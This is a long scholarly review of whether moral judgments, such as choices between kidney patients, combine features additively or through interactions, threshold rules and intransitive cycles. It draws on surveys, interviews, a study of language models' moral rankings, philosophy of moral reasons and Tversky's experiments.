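A study with a different kind of dilemma suggests that shifts in weights can be orderly rather than a sign of confusion. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked 1,745 US adults about a war that one country is certain to win. That country can fight the enemy's army or bomb the enemy's civilians to force an earlier surrender. In one version, six million soldiers will die if there is no bombing, and killing four million civilians would save all of them. Intermediate options would save about three soldiers for every two civilians killed.

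Each participant chose the option that felt morally right in 21 versions with different numbers of deaths. They did this once with civilians who opposed the war and soldiers who were conscripts, and again, in random order, with one change: either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers were volunteers. At least once, 71% of participants chose a compromise in which some civilians and some soldiers died.

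The second round tests for an interaction. The soldiers are volunteers whichever option the participant picks, so in an additive model any points for volunteering cancel out and cannot affect the choice. Yet 78% of participants gave different answers in the two rounds. To describe the average answers, the researchers fitted a formula that is very close to:

rightness = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

Here c is the number of civilians spared, s is the number of soldiers saved and α is the weight on civilians. The weight was 0.61 when neither group was willing, 0.49 when the civilians supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. In the version with six million soldiers and four million civilians, the formula implies sparing about 2.0, 1.6 and 2.9 million civilians respectively.

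The square roots make the first million lives saved in either group add more to the total than the second million. This explains the compromises, since it is often best to save some of each group. The total is therefore nonlinear, but within each round civilians and soldiers still contribute to it separately. The interaction is between a group's willingness and the value of its lives.

To measure consistency, Guzmán and colleagues counted violations of an economic principle called the generalized axiom of revealed preference. A simple violation occurs when someone's choice in one version implies that option A is better than option B, and their choice in another implies the reverse. Violations can also involve longer chains of options. A participant could commit up to 152 violations over the 21 versions, and simulated participants who answered at random committed a median of 61.

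Real participants had far fewer violations. In the round where neither group was willing, 71% had none. Among those who compromised in that round, 59% had none and about 90% had seven or fewer. People who changed their answers between rounds were also mostly consistent within each round. Their changes usually made moral sense too. Of all participants, 69% never chose to kill more civilians because the soldiers had volunteered, or fewer because the civilians supported the war.

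The researchers conclude that people unconsciously compute how right each option is and pick the best. They argue that no inflexible rule could produce compromises this consistent, but a rule of always sparing half the civilians and half the soldiers would pass the test, apart from rounding, because the halfway point always has the largest product of c and s. The participants as a group were more flexible than that, since they saved a larger percentage of soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, but some individuals could still have followed the halfway rule.

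The study was partly aimed at Greene's theory, in which an emotional alarm against harming people competes with a deliberate calculation of lives saved. Greene replied that his theory allows for compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that their main evidence was the consistency of the compromises, and that no version of his theory explains this consistency.

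The war study's more important limitation for choices between patients is that it does not test whether people remain consistent when the weights have to change within one comparison. Each group's willingness stayed the same for 21 questions in a row, so participants could settle on one set of weights and keep using it. In a kidney survey, a single question may compare a young patient with an old one.

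### Ten language models and 25 people

Zhang and colleagues returned to the question of how several deeds combine, this time by asking ten AI language models which of two people was morally better. In the first stage, each person had done one act from a list of 229. In the second, each person had one of 160 profiles made up of two acts. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that works like the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being judged better.

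If a model adds, the sum of its ratings of two single acts should predict its rating of someone who has done both. On average, the sum explained 73% of the variance in the ratings of the 160 profiles. This is similar to the 74% for the imaginary judge who looked only at the worse deed, so it is little evidence of which rule the models use. Some of the unexplained variance is noise, because each model compared each profile with only 15 others.

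The more informative test compared profiles with nearly equal sums. Some combined an extreme virtue, such as pulling a stranger and a baby from a burning car, with a minor wrong, such as having drinks with a colleague during working hours. Others had two minor virtues, such as enforcing a rule and giving a homeless person a spare sandwich. The average sums were 2119 and 2120 points, but the profiles with an extreme virtue were rated 35 points higher (95% interval 24.5 to 43). A 35-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. The difference was positive in all ten models and remained when the researchers allowed for a curved relationship between the sums and the ratings.

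This pattern differs from giving extra weight to the worst deed. Suppose one person has an extreme virtue worth 8 and a minor wrong worth −2, while another has two minor virtues worth 3 each, so both sums are 6. With 70% of the weight on the worse act, the first person scores 1 and the second scores 3. The models favoured the first person, as they would if the more extreme act had more weight. In Birnbaum's pairs of bad deeds, the worst deed was also the most extreme, so both weightings predicted the same judgments. Reports that very bad deeds outweigh very good ones do not show how people judge someone with an extreme virtue and a minor fault.

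Zhang and colleagues also gave ten of the comparisons to 25 people. In five, one profile had a much higher sum, and people agreed with the models in 91% of their choices. The other five set an extreme virtue and a minor wrong against two minor virtues, and agreement was 62% (95% interval 49% to 76%). A majority sided with the models each time, but the interval includes an even split, so people may have no overall preference for the extreme virtue. They were less uniform than the models, which all favoured the same profile in each of these comparisons.

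Even a clear preference would not have shown that people do something other than add. The sums were equal according to the models' ratings of single acts, and the 25 participants did not rate single acts. Someone who thinks more highly of the rescue than the models do could add and still prefer the rescuer. Birnbaum's design avoids this problem because the test for parallel lines needs only judgments of the pairs. The 160 profiles include every combination of strengths for acts of different kinds, so researchers could use them to run the same test on people.

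## The philosophical case that moral reasons do not simply add

Birnbaum, Greene and other psychologists tested whether people's moral judgments follow a sum, while philosophers have asked whether moral reasons themselves add up. A moral reason is a fact that counts for or against an act, such as the fact that it would keep a promise or cause someone pain. On the simplest view, every reason has a fixed weight, and an act is right if the reasons for it have more total weight than the reasons against it. People who weigh a reason differently depending on which other reasons are present may be making a mistake if this view is true, but may be judging correctly if it is false.

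### Arguments from matched cases

Philosophers often test whether a fact matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that fact. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson describes how this method is used to test whether killing is worse than letting die. Philosophers construct two cases that are as alike as possible, except that one agent kills and the other only lets someone die.

James Rachels's 1975 paper *Active and passive euthanasia* contains the best-known pair of cases, which he uses to defend the view that the two kinds of euthanasia are morally equivalent. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels expects us to agree that Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's. He concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, so other facts must explain why most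 killings seem worse.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, calls this a contrast argument and objects to its hidden assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan thinks Rachels's conclusion follows only if a fact that matters at all makes a difference in every such pair. Kagan traces this assumption to the idea that an act's moral status is the sum of each factor's separate effect. Suppose that killing, rather than letting die, adds an amount K to an act's wrongness. In an additive model, everything the two cases share cancels out, so they always differ by K, and if K is zero in the bathtub, it is also zero in a hospital.

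Kagan replies that a different pair can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose a driver can avoid hitting a stranger only by swerving into a ditch and wrecking her car, and she drives on and kills him. Another driver sees a truck rolling towards a stranger and could stop it only by wrecking her car, but she drives past and he dies. Both drivers put a car above a life, yet many people would consider the killing much worse. Rough numbers for how wrong the four acts seem might be:

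| | Letting die | Killing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants to save a car | 4 | 10 |
| The agent wants the victim dead | 10 | 10 |

K is 6 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row, so the interaction contrast is −6. The contradiction has the same form as the one between the two pairs of kidney patients. Anyone who trusts both judgments must reject the idea that killing always makes the same difference.

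Some philosophers doubt one of the two judgments. Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equal. She asks us to imagine that killing the man responsible would bring the child back to life, and thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones. If she is right, killing does make a difference in the bathtub case, and asking who behaved worse was too crude a test to detect it.

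Warren Quinn thinks the question tests judgments of blame when it should test judgments of justification. On his view, killing is harder to justify than letting die, but the blame for an unjustified act depends mostly on the motive and the expected harm. He compares this to the right to privacy. The police need less justification than other citizens to enter someone's home, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by anyone else. Fixed weights could therefore determine what is justified even if Smith and Jones deserve equal blame.

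These replies weaken the evidence for an interaction between killing and motive. They do not affect Kagan's point about method, because a matched pair shows only what difference a fact makes in that pair. A philosopher needs a separate argument that the facts' effects add to extend the result to other cases.

### Changing the weights or changing the sum

Kagan separates two assumptions that the simple view combines. Additivity means that an act's moral status is the sum of what each factor contributes. Atomism means that other factors cannot change the size or direction of a factor's contribution. Giving up either assumption would allow the pattern in the table.

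We can still add moral reasons without atomism if the amount each reason contributes can depend on context. For example, killing contributes 6 when the agent wants to save a car and nothing when the agent wants the victim dead.

Each factor can have a fixed weight even if the weights don't add. Suppose an avoidable death counts for 4, killing for 10 and wanting the victim dead for 10, and an act is as wrong as its worst factor. Letting someone die to save a car then scores 4, while the other three acts score 10 because each involves killing or wanting the victim dead.

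Kagan also asks why factors should add instead of, say, multiply. If the factors are all positive numbers, multiplying them ranks acts in the same order as adding their logarithms, so an additive model can reproduce the ranking. An additive model may be unable to do this only if a factor can be zero or negative. For example, the factor for self-defence would be zero if self-defence cancelled the wrongness of killing altogether.

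*Exploring Alternatives to the Simple Model* (2011) examines whether philosophers can keep atomism in this way. They would have to explain what it means for killing to contribute 10 in the bathtub case, where replacing it with letting die would change nothing. In a sum, a factor's contribution is the difference it makes. An atomist who gives up sums needs another account of contribution, and the chapter considers whether the work of the British philosopher W. D. Ross can provide one.

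The two options are equivalent here for research on choices because they give the same four scores. In both, the effect of killing depends on the agent's aim, so killing and aim interact.

### Wholes and their parts

In 1903, the English philosopher G. E. Moore rejected additivity but kept atomism. He argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes organic unities. For example, a painting made of two contrasting halves might have a value of 10 even though each half has a value of 2 on its own, because the contrast makes the painting good and neither half contains any contrast. On Moore's view, each half keeps its value of 2 inside the painting, and the extra 6 belongs to the whole.

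Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that additivity rules out much less than philosophers usually think. One of his examples is a view inspired by Immanuel Kant, that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Brown illustrates it with these values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

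Happiness adds 2 points in the top row and subtracts 2 in the bottom row, so its main effect is zero. The interaction contrast is 6 − 4 − 0 + 2 = 4. The example also violates the weak version of preferential independence, which the kidney example satisfies when dependents add a little for old patients too.

No score for virtue plus a score for happiness can produce this table. But Brown proves that we can always find some parts whose values add up to the right totals. In this case, the parts are four statements, each of which rules out one combination:

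| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| The person is not both virtuous and happy | −2 |
| The person is not both virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
| The person is not both vicious and unhappy | 2 |
| The person is not both vicious and happy | 4 |

Exactly three of these are true of any person. For someone virtuous and happy, their values add up to 0 + 2 + 4 = 6, and for someone vicious and happy, to −2 + 0 + 2 = 0. The values come from working backwards from the totals, and this works for any totals. Additivity of this kind therefore allows any ranking of the four people.

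Brown concludes that additivity matters only when the parts could exist on their own, like halves of a painting that could be cut in two. His statements can't exist on their own, because no one can be "not both virtuous and happy" without also being something more specific, such as vicious and unhappy. Only the specific combinations matter in practice.

Brown's account does not justify the additive models that researchers fit to surveys. Each of Brown's statements is about both virtue and happiness, but no term in an additive model combines the two. For four kinds of person, Brown's account has four free numbers and can fit any values, while an additive model has only three.

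### Reasons that change with their context

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects atomism, which he compares to a kitchen scale, where a kilogram of butter weighs the same whatever else is in the pan. Under his alternative, holism about reasons, a fact that favours an act in one context may favour it more, less or not at all in another, or even count against it.

Holists have names for the facts that cause these changes. An enabler allows something to count as a reason, and a disabler prevents it. An intensifier strengthens a reason, and an attenuator weakens it. None of these facts has to be a reason for or against the act itself. Kant's view of happiness is an example of a change in direction, since he holds that vice turns happiness from good to bad.

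Coercion is a typical disabler. Having promised to do something is normally a reason to do it, but perhaps not if someone extracted the promise with threats. An additive model can represent this apparent interaction between promising and coercion. A promise cannot be coerced unless it exists, so there are only three possibilities: no promise, a free promise and a coerced one. The model can treat these as three values of a single feature, worth perhaps 0, 5 and 0 points.

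To show an interaction, we need two features that can vary separately, such as whether a promise was coerced and how important it is. Suppose a minor promise is worth 3 points and a major one 8 if made freely, and both are worth nothing if coerced. Importance then adds 5 points to a free promise and none to a coerced one, which no additive model can represent. Having children and the children's ages can't vary separately, because a patient without children has no children's ages. Coercion raises the same problem when paired with whether a promise was made, because there must be a promise for it to be coerced.

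Kamm defends a similar idea, the principle of contextual interaction, which holds that a property's moral effect can differ between contexts. The distinction between killing and letting die may be an example. Asscher (2008), in *The Moral Distinction Between Killing and Letting Die in Medical Cases*, argues that it matters in some medical cases but not in others. When a dying patient in agony asks for death, many people see little moral difference between giving a lethal injection and withholding treatment. But when a patient wants to live, a doctor with too little medicine may let the patient die to save five others, but may not kill the patient to save them. If these judgments are correct, the distinction matters more in the second case. The patient's wishes may explain this, but the cases also differ in who benefits, so a clean test would change only the wishes.

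An outweighed reason can look like one that has lost its force. Most people approve of diverting a trolley from five people towards one, although this kills the one. To test whether killing is no worse than letting die when someone only redirects a threat, Kamm puts five people on each track. Diverting the trolley now seems clearly wrong, so killing must still count against it. Fixed weights explain both judgments. If each death counts for 1 and killing adds 2 against diverting, the total against diverting is 3 when one person is on the other track and 7 when five are, while the total in favour is 5 in both cases.

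Dancy also defends particularism, which goes further than holism. *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) explains that particularists think no finite description can capture when a fact gives us a reason, or how the reasons in a case combine. Holism alone does not imply this. The score in the worked example, 2y + yd + 0.75t, makes the weight on dependents vary with age, but it is still a finite formula. Researchers can hope to learn a formula like that from people's choices, but if particularism is true, the best they can hope for is an approximation.

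### Setting the weights before adding them

Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, agrees with Dancy about holism but thinks it is compatible with weighing reasons on a scale. Even physical weight depends on context, since objects weigh less in space than on Earth. Tucker gives each reason a default weight, which context can change into an "embedded weight". The scale then adds up the embedded weights.

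In the kidney example, having dependents could have a default weight of 1 that old age disables. The embedded weight would be 1 for a young patient and 0 for an old one, which gives exactly the scores in the worked example. Tucker calls his theory additive because its last step is a sum. It is not additive in the sense used for scoring rules, since the effect of having dependents still varies with age. His reply therefore defends the idea of a scale but does not support rules that give a feature the same weight in every profile.

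Tucker uses the same approach when benefits seem to count for less as they accumulate. Suppose that helping only Bert or only Ernie counts for 10, while helping both counts for 18. Tucker says that each benefit weakens the other from 10 to 9, which gives the total of 18. Whether this is an interaction depends on how we list the features. If "Bert benefits" and "Ernie benefits" are two features, the interaction contrast is 18 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −2. But if the feature is the number of people who benefit, the values 0, 10 and 18 form a curve, which an additive model can represent.

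In John Horty's example, heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but together they may be a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat more bearable. Tucker replies that heat and rain matter only because they make the run unpleasant, so only the unpleasantness should be weighed. Schwarz's defence of additivity in *Is value additive?* likewise begins by assuming that some things, such as freedom from pain, are ultimate bearers of value. Redescribing the features in this way could remove other interactions too.

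Dalia Drai objects that holists can escape any counterexample by choosing whatever weights and disablers give the right answer. Tucker answers that a modifier has to work consistently across many cases. One of his examples shows how this could limit holists' choices. Suppose a man can save either his wife or two strangers, and we think he is permitted to save his wife. Her life and each stranger's life count for 1. Their marriage could be a separate reason worth 1, or it could double the weight of her life. Both explanations give a total of 2. Tucker prefers doubling, because the man would save his wife for her own sake, not also for the sake of the marriage.

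Other choices could also help us tell the explanations apart. Suppose everyone faces a loss only a hundredth as bad as death. If being married always adds 1 point, protecting the wife counts for 1.01 points and outweighs protecting 100 strangers. If marriage doubles her weight, protecting her counts for only as much as protecting two strangers. If marriage adds a point only when her death would end it, she counts for no more than one stranger. Drai's objection is therefore serious when we consider a single case, but less serious when we compare many.

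### When one reason is enough and when both are needed

Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, argues against the simple view that reasons add, without assuming that their weights change. In some cases, either of two reasons is enough. If you promised your grandmother to give money to homeless people and you meet someone in need, you should give, and either your promise or the kindness of giving would be reason enough. In other cases, you need both reasons. A witness should testify to seeing someone plot against the state only if this is true and the state is legitimate, since the testimony would be dishonest if it were false and unjust if the state were illegitimate.

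In Keeling's model, x is 1 if a fact is present and −1 if it is absent, and you should act if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is high enough. The total is w₁ − w₂ when only the first fact is present, and w₂ − w₁, the same number with the opposite sign, when only the second is. Whether either reason suffices or both are needed, these two situations must get the same verdict. This is possible only if both totals are zero, so the weights must be equal and the verdict depends on how the model treats ties. Either reason suffices if a tie is enough for acting, and both are needed if it is not, so no single rule for ties works for both kinds of case.

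The proof is correct, but the model is unusually restrictive. It assumes that the absence of a reason counts against acting as strongly as its presence counts in favour, and that nothing else affects the balance. Adding a constant solves the problem. With both weights equal to 1, the total is 2 with both reasons, 0 with one and −2 with neither. Adding 1 to every total makes one reason enough to favour acting, while subtracting 1 makes both necessary.

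Keeling objects that such a constant corresponds to nothing we notice when we deliberate. It would also have to differ between the two kinds of case, and choosing it based on the verdict we want would be circular.

However, an ordinary reason against acting can produce the same pattern. Suppose two reasons for acting each count for 1 if present and 0 if absent. If the reason against acting counts for 0.5, one reason for acting is enough. If it counts for 1.5, both are needed. In another of Keeling's examples, you should buy a plant only if it needs little water and also flowers in summer. The price is an obvious reason against buying it, and you can know the price before you decide. Keeling accepts that the proof does not apply when the background reasons are unbalanced. He sees no obvious reason to think they are unbalanced in his examples, but the plant's price seems to be such a reason.

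The dilemma therefore refutes only a narrow kind of additive model, not the kind that researchers fit to choices between patients. In those models, the rival's score has the same role as the cost. A patient may need one advantage to beat a weak rival and two to beat a strong one, even if the advantages do not interact.

Keeling also describes a case that no constant can fix. A bomb explodes if exactly one of two switches is flipped, and a different villain is trying to reach each switch. We should panic if exactly one villain succeeds, but not if both or neither do. In any additive model, the scores for the two situations with one successful villain add up to the same total as the scores for "both" and "neither". But the first two scores would have to be above the threshold for panic and the other two at or below it, so the totals could not be equal. Keeling admits that a defender of additivity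 can still say that the only real reason to panic is the explosion.

### From moral reasons to people's choices

None of these arguments shows how people choose. Someone who accepts holism might still use a quick sum to get through a 60-question survey, and someone who believes that reasons add might still give extra weight to the worst deed. Most of the philosophers' cases also concern whether an act is wrong or permissible, while respondents to a kidney survey choose which of two patients to favour.

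The judgments behind these arguments are a kind of psychological evidence, but they come from few people, and Rachels and Kamm disagree even about the Smith and Jones cases. Philosophers also choose cases because they are striking. One convincing case is enough to refute the claim that reasons always add, but it cannot show how common or how large interactions between reasons are in choices between ordinary patients.

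Philosophy can help more with the question of whether an interaction is a mistake. For example, no later outcome can show whether it is a mistake to think that a patient's dependents matter only when the patient is young. If all moral reasons had to add, that view would be wrong, or would be shorthand for something else, such as the children's need for care. But the philosophical arguments have not established that reasons must add, so researchers cannot dismiss the view as an error just because it breaks an additive rule.

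Tucker infers the weights of reasons from verdicts he considers correct, much as researchers fit models to the choices people make. In both cases, several sets of weights may fit equally well. Tucker can then ask for whose sake the man would save his wife, but researchers who record only choices cannot ask a similar question about their participants.

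## The case that people follow rules instead of weighing

Keswani and colleagues asked people to explain their choices between kidney patients as they made them, and many of the explanations sounded more like following rules than weighing features. Some participants ignored a feature below a certain value, or considered it only when a more important feature did not settle the choice. Someone who follows the same rule every time can therefore use a feature in one choice and not in the next. To researchers who record only the choices, the feature's weight will seem to have changed.

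### Rules that leave information out

Psychologists call such rules heuristics. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines these as mental processes that ignore part of the information. A lexicographic rule ranks the features and decides by the first one on which the options differ, as a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. If life-years come first and the patients differ on them, the other features don't affect the choice.

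The best-known lexicographic rule is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* as a form of "one-reason decision making". It is meant for factual questions, such as which of two German cities is larger, and goes through the clues from most to least reliable. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022) report in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* that it predicted new cases better on average than multiple regression across 20 real-world tasks, so using one reason at a time can be sensible. But in a choice between patients, the order of the features has to come from the person's priorities.

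Cousins and colleagues describe two rules that people may use in such choices. Under the prominent-feature heuristic, people first simplify the features, for instance by considering only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. They then decide by the most important feature on which the patients still differ. Under the tallying heuristic, people count how many features favour each patient. Tallying resembles the equally weighted sums that Dawes tested, but it also ignores the size of each advantage, so one extra year of life counts as much as 20.

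The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a rule that involves chance. An aspect is something an option either has or lacks, such as a wait of more than five years. Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, suggested that people pick an aspect, eliminate every option that lacks it, and repeat this until one option remains. More important aspects are more likely to come up. With two options, aspects that both share cannot eliminate either, so the chance of choosing A over B is:

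P(A over B) = (value of aspects only A has) / (value of aspects only A has + value of aspects only B has)

The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give the example of trips to Paris and Rome, each worth 1,000. People choose each trip equally often. If a dollar is added to the Paris trip, people will always choose it over Paris alone, but the dollar barely changes how often they choose it over Rome. A Bradley–Terry model would predict that they choose Paris plus a dollar about 50% of the time in both cases.

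Elimination by aspects can make fixed values look like shifting weights. Suppose youth is worth 2, dependents and a long wait are worth 1 each, and the alternative is an old patient with no dependents and a long wait. Dependents then raise the chance of being chosen from 0% to 50% for an old patient with a short wait, but only from 67% to 75% for a young patient with a short wait. Their value is the same in both cases, but someone who fitted a Bradley–Terry model would conclude that dependents matter more for old patients.

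This is the opposite of what the kidney interviewees said. The rule also cannot produce the reversal in the worked example, because both patients there are always the same age and the rule ignores aspects they share. It could produce the reversal only if "young and has dependents" counted as a separate aspect, which would reintroduce the interaction.

### Twenty interviews about kidneys

Keswani and colleagues recruited their 20 participants through the survey platform Prolific and interviewed them online between January and July 2024. The interviewers explained kidney failure and dialysis, then asked participants to imagine helping a hospital committee to write its allocation rules. Participants first discussed which features should matter. They then made three choices between two patients while thinking aloud. Each profile listed six features:

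- expected life-years gained from the transplant
- number of dependents
- obesity level
- weekly working hours after the transplant
- years on the waiting list
- number of past serious crimes

The first comparison was different for each participant. The two patients differed on only two features that the participant had called relevant, and each patient was better on one of them. The second and third comparisons were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers when they saw the same patients again. Of the 20 interviewees, 14 chose patient A in the second comparison and 12 did so in the third.

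To analyse the transcripts, the researchers used reflexive thematic analysis, in which they label passages and group the labels into broader themes. Two of them labelled the transcripts independently and then discussed their differences. This method can reveal ways of reasoning that a survey would miss, but it is not designed to measure how common they are. Ten participants used thresholds or treated a feature nonlinearly in some other way. Fewer people stand behind each specific pattern:

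| What participants reported | Number of participants |
|---|---|
| One feature settled a hard choice | 8 |
| Small differences in a relevant feature did not count | 7 |
| Waiting time counted only from about five years | 4 |
| Each patient got points for good features | 4 |
| Having dependents counted, but not how many | 3 |
| Child dependents counted only if they or the patient were young | 2 |
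| Dependents counted only if life-years were close | 1 |
| Waiting time counted for more when other features were close | 1 |

The rows overlap, and participants 2 and 18 each appear in four of them. Participant 18 treated one dependent the same as two because the suffering of a child who loses a parent is "enormous in both situations". They also ignored a two-year difference in waiting time and decided based on a five-year difference in life-years.

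The threshold for waiting time may partly depend on the briefing. The interviewers had told everyone that people on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and participants often used this figure to decide when waiting began to matter.

Most of these patterns are not interactions between features of the same patient. The thresholds for dependents and waiting time are points where a single feature's effect changes in a step. Whether a difference is small, or life-years are close, depends on the other patient.

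The remarks about young patients and young children describe an interaction. Stating them as a rule would not remove it, because the effect of dependents would still vary with age.

The evidence for this interaction is thin, however. Keswani and colleagues attribute the view to participants 2 and 11 in one passage, but in another they name participants 7 and 11 as favouring patients with young dependents. Participant 11 also changed their mind during the interview about whether dependents matter at all. Age was not among the six features in the profiles, so nobody had to apply the view to an actual choice. Even if the 20 participants were a random sample, two out of 20 would be compatible with anywhere from about 1% to 32% of the population holding the view.

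Participant 14 gave a reason that suggests another interaction. In the third comparison, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. Participant 14 chose A because 10 years could be the difference between "leaving a child and leaving a young adult". On this reasoning, the same 10 years are worth more to a patient with a child, which none of the simple rules above would capture.

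Some participants mixed rules with weights. Participant 15 counted three advantages for one patient and two for the other, then added that dependents and life-years deserved more weight. The two-stage model that Cousins and colleagues based on these interviews allows for this, because it simplifies each feature and then combines the results.

### A closeness rule that leads to a cycle

Participant 4 called life-years the "number one priority" and considered dependents only if the patients' life-years were close. To make this exact, suppose that the patient with more life-years wins unless the difference is 5 or less, in which case the patient with more dependents wins. Now consider three patients:

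| Patient | Life-years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

A and B differ by four life-years, so B wins on dependents. B and C also differ by four, so C wins on dependents. But A and C differ by eight, so A wins on life-years, which makes the choices circular.

No score assigned to each patient separately can reproduce these choices. B's score would have to be higher than A's, and C's higher than B's. C's score would then be higher than A's, yet A is chosen over C. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, points out that this argument does not depend on how the scores are calculated. A score that includes curves, thresholds or interactions between life-years and dependents therefore still cannot reproduce the choices.

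Making the model probabilistic does not help either, because a Bradley–Terry model always gives the patient with the higher score more than a 50% chance of being chosen. If someone applied the closeness rule without error and answered each of the three questions equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model would give all three patients the same score and predict 50% for every pair. The person would appear indifferent between the patients despite following a strict rule.

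The rule can also look like a change in weights. One dependent outweighs four life-years when B is compared with A, but two dependents do not outweigh eight life-years when C is compared with A. The person did not consider dependents in the second comparison, though a researcher might conclude that each dependent counted for less there.

Tversky called rules of this kind lexicographic semiorders. Manzini and Mariotti (2011), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, define them as rules that decide by the first criterion on which two options differ by more than a fixed threshold. Such rules can be reasonable when measurements are unreliable, as estimates of life-years are. But they make the result depend on the order of comparison. A committee that compared two patients, kept the winner and then brought in the third would choose C if it started with A and B, A if it started with B and C, and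 B if it started with A and C. Tversky considered this undesirable, but he doubted that people who use such shortcuts are necessarily irrational, since they save effort and may usually come close to their true preferences.

### Cycles in real choices

Tversky showed that some people choose in cycles. In his first experiment, students chose between gambles whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. The cards showed the chances as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Tversky tested 18 students and kept the eight whose early choices suggested a closeness rule. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles.

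Six of the eight students showed cycles in the predicted direction, and the result was statistically significant for five. One student took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles. But when choosing between the gamble with the largest prize and the one with the best chance of winning, the same student chose the largest prize only 15% of the time.

The second experiment was closer to a choice between patients. Students chose between college applicants with different percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky told them that intellectual ability was the most important feature but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He kept 15 of the 36 students and gave them profiles spaced to suit their own thresholds. Their choices formed a cycle in 31% of the sets of three applicants. Random errors around consistent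 preferences would have produced about 20%, and the closeness rule predicted 30%.

None of the 15 students realised that their choices were circular, and a few firmly denied it. When shown the record, one said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but thought the closeness rule was a reasonable way to choose.

These experiments show that cycles can happen, but not that they are common. Tversky selected the students and designed the options to produce cycles. When he changed the spacing of the gambles in a test with 36 new students, the number who showed the pattern fell from 13 to 6 in one set and 8 in another. A survey with randomly drawn patients might contain few sets of three patients that could reveal a closeness rule.

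A cycle also does not prove that someone has stopped weighing. Tversky describes a model in which people compare the options one feature at a time, turn each difference into an advantage for one side, and add up the advantages. Suppose that each extra dependent is worth 20 points and that an advantage in life-years is worth the square of the difference:

| Comparison | Points for life-years | Points for dependents | Winner |
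|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 16 for A | 20 for B | B |
| B and C | 16 for B | 20 for C | C |
| A and C | 64 for A | 40 for C | A |

The same cycle appears, although the person uses both features every time and never changes the formula. Tversky proved that with three or more features, this kind of model rules out cycles only if every advantage is proportional to the difference in subjective value, which makes the model equivalent to an ordinary additive one. So someone who plays down small differences without ignoring them can also end up with cycles.

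### Can people describe how they choose?

The kidney interviews also contain evidence against the rules account. After the three comparisons, Keswani and colleagues showed participants five strategies and asked how well each described their own decisions. Three were informal (following one's gut, avoiding regret and seeking satisfaction). The fourth was a set of if-then statements with cutoffs, and the fifth was giving each feature a priority weight. Most participants said priority weights described their decisions best, with if-then statements second.

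This is weaker support for weighing than it seems. The fifth strategy was to "add and/or compare the weights", so it also fits someone who compares priorities to find the most important feature and then ignores the rest. Participants could say which features had more weight but not how much more. Many also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Keswani and colleagues concluded that the five descriptions had not been very useful.

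Research on more ordinary choices gives some idea of how far to trust such reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine features. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature and whether they had used any of three shortcuts. The researchers compared these reports with models fitted to the choices.

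People knew their weights well. The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged .80 and .86 in the two studies of homes and .57 in the study of films. People were worse at describing their method. Only 35%, 36% and 47% in the three studies reported the right combination of shortcuts, although guessing would have given about 17%. Other people who saw the same choices and earned money for accuracy did worse on both counts, which suggests the choosers had some insight into their own thinking.

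If kidney choices are similar, the interviewees' remarks about which features mattered deserve more trust than their accounts of how they combined those features. The remark that dependents count only for young patients concerns both, and Morris and colleagues did not test reports of that kind.

Their results also partly support the rules account. Full weighing best described only 40% of participants, and about half of those who chose between homes seemed to use a single feature. However, people may take more care over who receives a kidney than over an imaginary rental, and six features are easier to keep in mind than nine.

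### When weights and rules give the same answers

Choices alone often cannot show whether people follow a rule or weigh considerations, because a weighted sum can produce the same choices as a rule. Suppose a patient gets 4 points for a large gain in life-years, 2 for having dependents and 1 for a long wait. Dependents and waiting time together are worth only 3, so they can never outweigh life-years, and waiting time can never outweigh dependents. The patient with the higher score is therefore always the one that a lexicographic rule would pick. Wang and colleagues explain that the two methods agree for yes-or-no features whenever each weight is larger than all the smaller weights combined.

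Rules that require several conditions are just as easy to imitate with weights. Wang and colleagues describe the psychologist Mandeep Dhami's model of London magistrates, in which a defendant gets bail only if none of three checks counts against them. Giving one point for each favourable check and requiring three points for bail leads to the same decisions.

In practice, take-the-best and a linear model often agree. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 51 real datasets from fields such as medicine and business. In half of them, more than 90% of the comparisons met conditions under which the two models agree. A similar problem arose in *Predicting moral judgments of corporate responsibility with formal decision heuristics* (2009), where people judged which of two companies had dealt more fairly with the consequences of the financial crisis. A weighted sum, an equally weighted sum and a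 lexicographic rule each predicted most participants' judgments better than chance, so beating chance is poor evidence that people used any one of them.

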